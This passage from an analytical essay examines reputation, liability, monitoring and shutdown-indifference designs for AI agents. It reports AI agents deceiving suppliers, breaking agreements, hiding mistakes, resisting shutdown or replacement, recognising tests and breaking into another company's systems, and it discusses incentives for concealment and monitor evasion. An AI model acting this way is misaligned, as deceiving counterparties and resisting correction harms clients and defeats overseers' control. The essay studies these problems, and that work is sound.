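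Evidence on later models is mixed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching a then-record average of $11,182. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3 when agents competed. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. But Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both results can be right because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios and Andon Labs used a competitive business.

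In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a written policy. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, averaging $14,428 over six runs.

Models may act differently when they think nobody real is affected. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Its successor, Fable 5.2, remembered the paper about the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recalled that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, as Backlund and Petersson had described in their account of the simulated customers. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap,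 ordered cautiously, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. So a model's conduct in the simulation, good or bad, may not carry over to real shops.

Profit is also an incomplete measure. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type mostly score how much an agent earns, and that final results reveal little about why it succeeded. The misconduct counts come from reading transcripts, so they depend on what the readers look for.

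None of the experiments varied everything that the argument about reputation involves.

| Experiment | Memory | Stakes | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson | Varied for GPT-4o mini, which sold less well with more of its history in view | Varied starting cash and daily fee for the same model | Not varied |
| Andon Labs' runs of 2026 | Present | Present, as a profit goal | Model varied, with no test of a lasting name |
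| Anthropic's replacement scenarios | Only the emails and instructions in view | Varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals | Not varied |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Only the current task | Varied the wording of the shutdown instruction | Not varied |
| Hao and Ho's hypothetical choices | No lasting memory | Varied what the model would lose | Varied what "I" refers to |

The memory comparison measured sales and net worth, not honesty. In the same paper, removing the daily fee didn't raise sales either, because the agents tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Vending-Bench has no overseer who tries to correct the agent, so its results are more relevant to concealment than to resistance to shutdown.

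### How notes can change what an agent pursues

An agent could acquire a motive to hide things even if nobody gave it one. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its goals, even when the goals stay the same. He compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. In his AI example, a model trained to be helpful and harmless to people concludes that some AIs are people and saves this as a note. It would then apply its values very differently.

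The invoice agent could start hiding mistakes without any such philosophical discovery. Suppose it notices that two clients left after it told them about mistakes, and saves the note "clients leave when they hear about errors". The note is true and useful, and the agent's instructions still tell it only to serve clients well and keep their business. But the next time it finds a mistake, the note gives it a reason to stay silent.

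Memory can also turn an occasional choice into a habit. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that schemes only occasionally at first might come to scheme consistently through updates to its long-term memory. Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments shows how this might begin. An agent that reads its own policy before each order no longer has to decide each time whether to be honest.

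Herd says that developers should prevent agents from learning beliefs that change their alignment, but that these beliefs are hard to separate from useful ones. The owner of agent 22 can't simply delete every note about clients leaving, because those notes may also help the agent improve. Deleting the harmful notes has little downside as long as the agent doesn't value its memory for its own sake.

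Herd acknowledges that there is little evidence. He cites chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and wanted to survive, and conversations between models that drifted towards radical statements, but says he hadn't looked deeply into those reports. He thinks reflection might make an agent's values more coherent, for better or worse. He proposes a test in which an agent with a memory store forms beliefs in a text-based world, and researchers measure whether its values shift. This test is feasible with existing systems.

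### Designs that give the agent less to protect

One option is to show clients the ratings but hide them from the agent, and never train the model on them. The agent then has no record to defend, so the ratings can't deter it from behaving badly. Clients can still drop bad agents, which costs their owners money, so selection still works, as it did in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market.

This separation is hard to maintain because an agent with web access can look up its own page in the registry. Ratings also shape the agent indirectly when its owner keeps the best-rated version, which may be one that hides its faults.

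A second design limits the agent's concern to the current task. It wants today's batch of invoices to go well and gives no weight to tomorrow's clients. If the owner withholds a reward of 10 when a check finds misconduct, and checks catch one case in twenty, the deterrent is only 0.5, compared with 9.5 for the agent that values its whole future. But the agent has little reason to resist retraining between batches. It might still resist a shutdown during a batch, as some models did in Palisade's tests, so its instructions should give stopping when told to priority over finishing.

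Owners can also reward agents for admitting mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent loses 40 if it admits a mistake and 9.5 on average if it stays silent. A reward of more than 30.5 makes reporting the better choice, but a reward above 40 would let the agent gain by making mistakes and reporting them. With a reward of 35, the agent loses 5 for each mistake it reports, so it still has a reason to avoid mistakes, though only about half as strong as before.

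More checking makes the reward easier to set. If the client would discover 20% of mistakes, an agent that stays silent loses 38 on average, and any reward between 2 and 40 works. The reward should apply only to honest mistakes, and the agent should never keep what it gained from a fault it reports, because otherwise it could steal and then collect a reward for confessing.

In the same way, an agent can earn a reward for accepting correction. But the reward for accepting a shutdown would have to match all the value the agent expects from continuing to run. Otherwise, the agent would still be better off resisting when it could.

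### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

Utility indifference is a proposal to build that reward into the agent's objective. Whenever someone presses the off switch, the objective adds a credit equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing. An agent with a continuation value of 190 gets a credit of 190, so it loses nothing by stopping. No money changes hands, because the credit exists only in the function that the agent maximises. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says that the agent should want the switch to keep working, but should not want to make anyone press it or stop them from pressing it.

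How strongly the threat of losing clients still deters misconduct depends on which record determines the compensation. Suppose agent 22 steals, its clients find out and leave, and its owner then switches it off. If the compensation is based on the agent's prospects just before the shutdown, the agent gets nothing, and the deterrent is as strong as before. If it is based on the agent's prospects before the theft came to light, the agent gets 190 either way, and the shutdown cancels its punishment. Even under the first rule, the agent has a reason to hide mistakes, because a clean record raises both its income and its compensation.

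An agent that is indifferent to being shut down also has no incentive to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or to make sure its owner has the information needed to decide whether to shut it down. Soares and colleagues looked for objectives that would also pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems the agent builds. They found some interesting proposals but none that met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open".

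Thornley proposes a different kind of indifference, in which an agent has preferences only between futures where it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer ten profitable weeks to ten unprofitable ones, but would have no preference between running for ten weeks and running for twenty. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly like this, but it's unclear how well the training would work on a large model running a real business.

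This would preserve part of the discipline. The agent would still be worse off if it lost clients within its lifetime, but the threat of switching it off would have no effect. If agent 22 has ten periods left, its future rents are worth about 76, so a 5% chance of detection deters misconduct that would gain it up to 3.8, compared with 9.5 for an agent that expects to continue indefinitely. It may still hide mistakes to keep its clients during those ten periods.

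Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and suggest building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangers of self-preservation and provide a warning when such an AI gains dangerous abilities. They also answer the objection by Soares and colleagues that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. But the design would not work as a basis for reputation, because an agent whose only goal is to be shut down has no use for future clients, and misconduct might even get it shut down. The owner would have to promise shutdown as a reward for good work, and the agent would then be working for that reward rather than to protect its reputation.

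### Promises to keep retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. It did so partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

A promise to store a model's weights after shutdown could make shutdown less of a loss to a model that cares about its weights. It would do little for one that identifies with a running process, and nothing for an agent that wants to keep its clients, since it can't serve them while its weights are in storage. The model also has to believe the promise, and it usually can't check whether anyone has kept earlier ones.

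A promise to preserve a model whatever it does leaves most of its incentive to protect its reputation in place, because it can still lose clients through misconduct. Making preservation depend on good behaviour would deter misconduct more strongly, but it would also give a model that had already misbehaved a new reason to hide what it had done.

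## Should the stake belong to the model or to the people behind it?

When agent 22 diverts a payment and its clients leave, the loss falls on its owner, because the agent owns nothing. Some legal scholars would change this by letting AI systems own property, or by creating companies that AIs run. The alternative is to leave AIs without assets and make sure an operator always pays for the damage.

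### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Their reason is human safety, and they take no position on whether AIs can suffer. They mean systems roughly as capable as people, with some goals their makers didn't intend and some chance of escaping human control. An agent that only checks invoices is far from that, but the article makes a detailed case for giving an AI something of its own to lose.

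Under current law an AI is property, so its developer can delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the developer's, and can keep everything it earns. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives people who expect resistance a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which "attack" means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, that includes shutting down or retraining an AI.

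| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A legal right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Suppose humans still make AIs work for them but treat them better, so that AIs get 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to a war that would get them 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, since AIs need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Such a right also reduces humans' gains,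 so AIs have reason to doubt that it will last.

Trade gives both sides more to share. If nobody can enforce a contract, the buyer does better by not paying and the seller by not delivering, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If a court can enforce it, both keep their word and each gets 3. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court for the loser to sue in. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a new vaccine, and the parties can repeat them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned just over 5,000, which is more than a successful attack would have brought.

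Klein and Leffler's firms stay honest for the same reason, since continuing business is worth more to them than cheating once. Property also makes smaller penalties possible. A court could fine an AI that has money, or bar it from a line of business as it would a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs with these rights might have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. They would also deny AIs broad privacy and the right to copy or improve themselves freely. These rules would support reputation by making misconduct easier to detect and new identities harder to create.

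### How patient would both sides have to be?

The figure of 1,667 exchanges is calculated without discounting, so a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor d, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − d), which is 60 when d is 0.95 and exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994.

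Frequent trade makes this easier to achieve. Each side must value gains a year from now at about 80% of today's or more if they trade every day, and at 97% or more if they trade once a week. An AI with an even chance of being replaced within a year would value endless daily trade at about 1,580 at most, so it would still gain by attacking. Larger exchanges would also help, but each one would have to be worth more than 250 at a discount factor of 0.95.

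Salib and Goldstein's numbers are illustrative, but whatever the numbers, trade keeps the peace only if the AI expects to be around to benefit from it. Contract rights therefore achieve little if the owner can delete the AI at will.

Even patient parties might fight, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, getting 1,000 instead of 0. Each side therefore needs a reason to believe the other will keep trading. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still take an AI's work without paying, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate. They also cite a randomised trial by Jha and Shayo (2019), in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. The trial studied people, and AIs might react differently.

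### Power, enforcement and stable aims

A peace that both sides prefer to war can still be very unequal. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from war, so both prefer any division that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from war and humans only 8%. Both would still gain by avoiding war, but the AI could demand nearly everything. At present developers have the advantage, and a developer that is almost certain to win can offer its model next to nothing.

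Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI whose time is very valuable might pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein accept that this stops working if AIs and people compete for something people need to live, such as energy.

Enforcing a contract against an AI may also be difficult. A court can fine an AI only if it can find the AI's money, so an AI that can move its funds to an anonymous wallet risks little. Today's systems can be poor negotiators too. Salib and Goldstein mention a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They would wait to grant such rights until AIs can reliably use them to their own benefit.

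The most serious objection for language models is that their aims may not be stable. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, which they think is plausible if the copies of one system share the same goals. But Hao and Ho's training changed which losses a model tried to avoid. If an owner promises a model computing time and then retrains it to want none, it is unclear whether the owner still owes anything, or to whom. If two copies of a model with different notes claim the same bank account, a court would first have to decide which copy owns it.

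### Can a developer make a credible promise to its model?

Some researchers have proposed smaller deals that need no new law. For example, a developer could promise to give a model computing time, or to donate to a cause it favours, if the model admits to hidden goals.

Suppose a model values keeping its goals secret at 60, and the developer offers 100 for a confession. Accepting is worthwhile only if the model thinks the developer is more than 60% likely to pay. The model can't rely on the courts because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an owner is currently free to break its promises to an AI. It has to rely on the developer's reputation, like a customer who can't judge a garage's work or afford to sue.

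Once the model has confessed, the developer gains nothing more from that model by paying. The developer's main selfish reason to pay is that later models may learn whether it kept its promise. The developer will probably still exist then, and it wouldn't change its name to avoid a small debt. But the model usually can't check whether the payment arrived, and the developer has a lot of control over what later models learn about its record.

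Safety testing makes promises even less credible. Researchers often place models in invented situations, such as the fictional companies in Anthropic's replacement experiments. If only one offer in 100 were real and a model couldn't tell which, it would value a promise of 100 at 1. A developer could reserve certain words for real offers, but other people could copy them. The developer could also give the money to an outside trustee in advance and let the trustee report what happened to it. The developer would then have less to gain by breaking its promise, and outsiders could check whether it had paid.

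Deals also work only if the model wants something the developer can provide later. A generous reward for confessing could lead models to claim hidden goals they don't have.

### A company that AIs run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tries to settle which AI a right or duty belongs to, and distinguishes thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity traces every action by an AI to a human principal, so that courts can hold the people who make and use AIs responsible. Thick identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. When people can't fully control their AIs, the law has to influence the AIs' behaviour directly, and it needs thick identity to do so.

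Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), an A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners must disclose who they are, and a public record shows any change of ownership. The AIs that run it can come from different developers.

If agent 22 worked through an A-corp, clients would sign contracts with the company and pay into its account. The company might use 50 copies of agent 22, another model for difficult invoices, and helpers that exist for a few seconds. A client who lost money could sue without working out which of them had made the mistake. Clients could also find out when the company changed owners, so the owner couldn't secretly sell the company's reputation. But the ownership record wouldn't show whether the company had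 switched to a cheaper model.

Disclosing the owners provides thin identity. Hu and colleagues explain how the proposal would produce thick identity by pointing to resources such as computing power. Because A-corps own these resources, Arbel and colleagues expect them to organise themselves into persistent entities that have coherent goals and respond to legal incentives.

In agent 22's company, for example, damages for a forged invoice would come out of the account that pays for everyone's computing time. The AIs running the company would then have a reason to check a careless copy's work or stop using that copy. Even if they didn't care about money, companies that tolerated costly mistakes would be more likely to go bankrupt. Bankruptcy also raised accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, although the agents knew nothing about the rules.

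This works only for mistakes that somebody notices. Undetected fraud adds to the company's account and helps it survive, so competition between A-corps could favour those that hide their faults best.

### Are lasting AI companies desirable?

An A-corp with stable goals would be easier to deter than a shifting collection of agents, because it would have money and future business to lose. It would also have more reason to resist being shut down. In *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, Pearson (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. Human executives also take risks to save failing firms, but they can go to prison. If A-corps survive by protecting their resources, competition may select for self-protection even if nobody intended it.

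When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, its owners usually lose only what they put into it. If an A-corp with €10,000 in assets causes €1 million of damage, its victims can recover at most €10,000, even if the owners have already taken out much larger profits. The owners may also lose future income, but not if they set up the A-corp for a single dishonest job. Lawmakers could require A-corps to keep a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance, which would make them safer to deal with but more expensive to start.

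Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that people could use agents' legal personhood to escape liability. They report that Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal by President Javier Milei for companies that humans create and own but agents operate. Pearson says human shareholders would be optional under the same plan. If Pearson is right, such a company could exist without the human owner that Arbel and colleagues rely on for thin identity. In July 2026, Delaware introduced a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

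Thin identity seems useful for any agent that can do serious damage. The case for thick identity is weaker as long as people can still inspect, limit and replace the agent. In that case, an AI company with lasting goals would be another party for the owner to control, even though clients may only need someone to compensate them.

### Making the operator pay

Making the operator liable avoids many of these difficulties. The operator already has assets and can appear in court, and it may stay in business when the model changes. It can respond to the threat of loss by choosing a better model, checking more work or limiting the agent's permissions. The model doesn't need a future of its own to protect, so the threat gives it no new reason to resist being switched off.

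Suppose an operator could spend €2,000 a month on extra checks that cut the monthly chance of a €1 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. The checks would lower the expected damage from €10,000 to €2,000 a month, so an operator that has to pay for all the damage would save €8,000 by spending €2,000. An operator with only €100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the checks would save it only €800. It may skip them, even though they would reduce the expected damage by more than they cost.

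A bond posted in advance ensures that some money is available for victims and makes theft less profitable. But a bond that covered the whole €1 million would tie up a lot of capital to guard against a rare accident. Insurance spreads that cost over many operators. An insurer that can see whether operators make the checks might charge those that do about €2,000 a month plus its costs, and those that don't €10,000 plus costs. If it charges everyone the same, careful operators pay for careless ones, and insured operators have less reason to be careful. Hu and colleagues note that insurers don't yet have the actuarial methods to price agents' risks. Past claims may also be a poor guide if operators change their models every few months.

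Victims need to find the operator before they can make a claim. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design, from an August 2026 workshop, that works somewhat like car licence plates. An operator registers an agent with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier. The other party to a transaction can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for more details, such as who authorised a large transfer. As with identity binding, victims could learn through a legal process who is responsible.

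This approach protects privacy and still allows victims to seek compensation, but it may do less for public reputation. The design uses "pairwise" identifiers, which normally means that an agent has a different one for each party it deals with. Two clients of agent 22 might not know they had dealt with the same agent unless the registry combined their reports.

Hadfield and colleagues also propose that AI developers regularly publish "model deployment cards" on how their models behave in use, including how often agents cheat or try to escape. This would give clients evidence about a developer's models across many operators. But developers would be reporting on themselves, so one that looked hard for misconduct could appear worse than one that didn't.

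Buyers may also not care about some of the harm an agent causes. In Chan's example, several companies use the same developer's agent to manage their stock, and malicious instructions on one supplier's website could sabotage all of their agents. Customers are unlikely to choose an agent by how much it adds to this kind of risk, so Chan expects developers to have weaker incentives to reduce it. Liability for harm to other people can strengthen those incentives.

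### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hadfield and colleagues say the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, which then faced the consequences. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and that a US senator opened an inquiry into the break-in.

The case shows that an operator can suffer consequences for actions its agents chose. The operator could investigate, change its safeguards and stop further training without needing its agents to care about their own record.

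But the prospect of a scandal didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI had a valuable reputation before July and still failed to contain its agents. Liability and reputation can lead a company to take more care, but not enough if it underestimates the danger. This was also a favourable case for tracing, because a large, well-known company was running its own agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tracing may fail if attackers hide their involvement or an agent runs itself on poorly monitored computers.

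### Long chains and missing owners

Suppose agent 22 asks another company's agent to look up a supplier's bank details, and that agent passes the job to a third. The third returns a false account number, and the client loses the money. Hu and colleagues fear that in such a chain, a person with little understanding or control of what happened will take the blame. They call this a "moral crumple zone" (Elish, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

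If each step can be traced 90% of the time, an investigator will trace all the steps in a five-step chain only about 59% of the time. But the client may not need the whole chain traced. The law could make agent 22's operator pay the client and let that operator claim the money from the company it hired, which could then claim from the next. Each company would need to identify only the one it dealt with directly. A company that couldn't identify its subcontractor would bear the loss itself, so it would have a reason to turn down anonymous agents. The rule might also persuade the operator to use shorter chains.

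Claims passed down the chain stop at the first company that can't pay. If the second company earned ten cents for the lookup and has almost no assets, agent 22's operator bears the loss. The operator may not have caused the mistake, but it chose the subcontractor and could have insisted on a bond or insurance.

These rules are easier to impose in some settings than in others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three settings. In one, a single organisation governs every agent. In another, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, so a marketplace could require bonds as a condition of entry. In the third, the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and no single organisation can put many of the necessary controls in place.

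If an agent has no owner, there is nobody to hold liable. Hu and colleagues list agents created by other agents, agents abandoned while still running, and agents that control their own digital wallets, and they expect more of them in future. Abandoned agents are the easiest to deal with, because the last registered owner could remain liable until someone shuts the agent down or takes it over. The same rule could make operators responsible for agents that their own agents create.

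The most practical way to deal with an agent that nobody registered may be to cut off the resources it needs. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to show identification before they open bank accounts or rent AI chips. The bank or chip provider would then have to check that someone is responsible for the agent. An agent could get around the banks by using cryptocurrency, so Hadfield and colleagues also suggest training models to refuse to use it without a person's permission. That wouldn't stop someone who retrains a model to accept cryptocurrency.

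An ownerless agent is also the strongest case for Salib and Goldstein's approach, because fines and the loss of future trade could still affect it if it had property. But the agent would have to act to protect that property, and courts would have to be able to seize it. For the agents that companies use today, requiring a responsible owner seems easier than giving every agent its own property.

### Limits and monitoring instead of reputation

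Hu and colleagues would rather restrict what agents can do in advance than punish them afterwards. In their approach, cryptography ties an agent's identity to its configuration, a monitoring system compares its actions with what its operator declared it would do, and software restricts or stops the agent when the two differ. This doesn't depend on the agent remembering or fearing penalties.

Some of these controls need very little checking by people. Software can enforce the earlier rule that the invoice agent may pay only known suppliers and at most €2,000 at a time. The operator should also cap the daily total, since 400 payments of €2,000 a day would still add up to €800,000.

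But the software can't detect when a €1,500 invoice from a known supplier is €300 too high. To catch that, somebody has to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery, which is work that reputation was supposed to make unnecessary. A second AI system could do it, but then the operator has to find out how reliable that system is.

Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2 of the 400 invoices. A monitor flags 80% of wrong approvals and 1% of correct ones, or about six invoices a day. The operator can check all six and use its remaining 14 checks on a random sample of the rest. The chance that someone checks a given wrong approval rises from 5% to about 81%. If the monitor flags 10% of correct approvals instead, it flags about 41 invoices a day, more than the operator can check, and the chance falls to about 39%.

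The operator still has to test the monitor, but one set of tests can cover thousands of invoices, and several clients can share the cost. The operator needs to repeat the tests as models change, because an agent may learn which mistakes the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explored how their proposed controls would work together.

Good monitoring also makes reputation more effective. With an 81% chance of detection, the risk of losing the future business worth 190 in the earlier example deters misconduct that would gain up to about 153. When checks caught one case in twenty, that limit was 9.5.

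Someone still needs a reason to set strict limits and to pay for the monitor. Chan warns that companies may set default spending limits too high because their interests differ from their users'. An operator that must pay for the damage has a reason to lower those limits.
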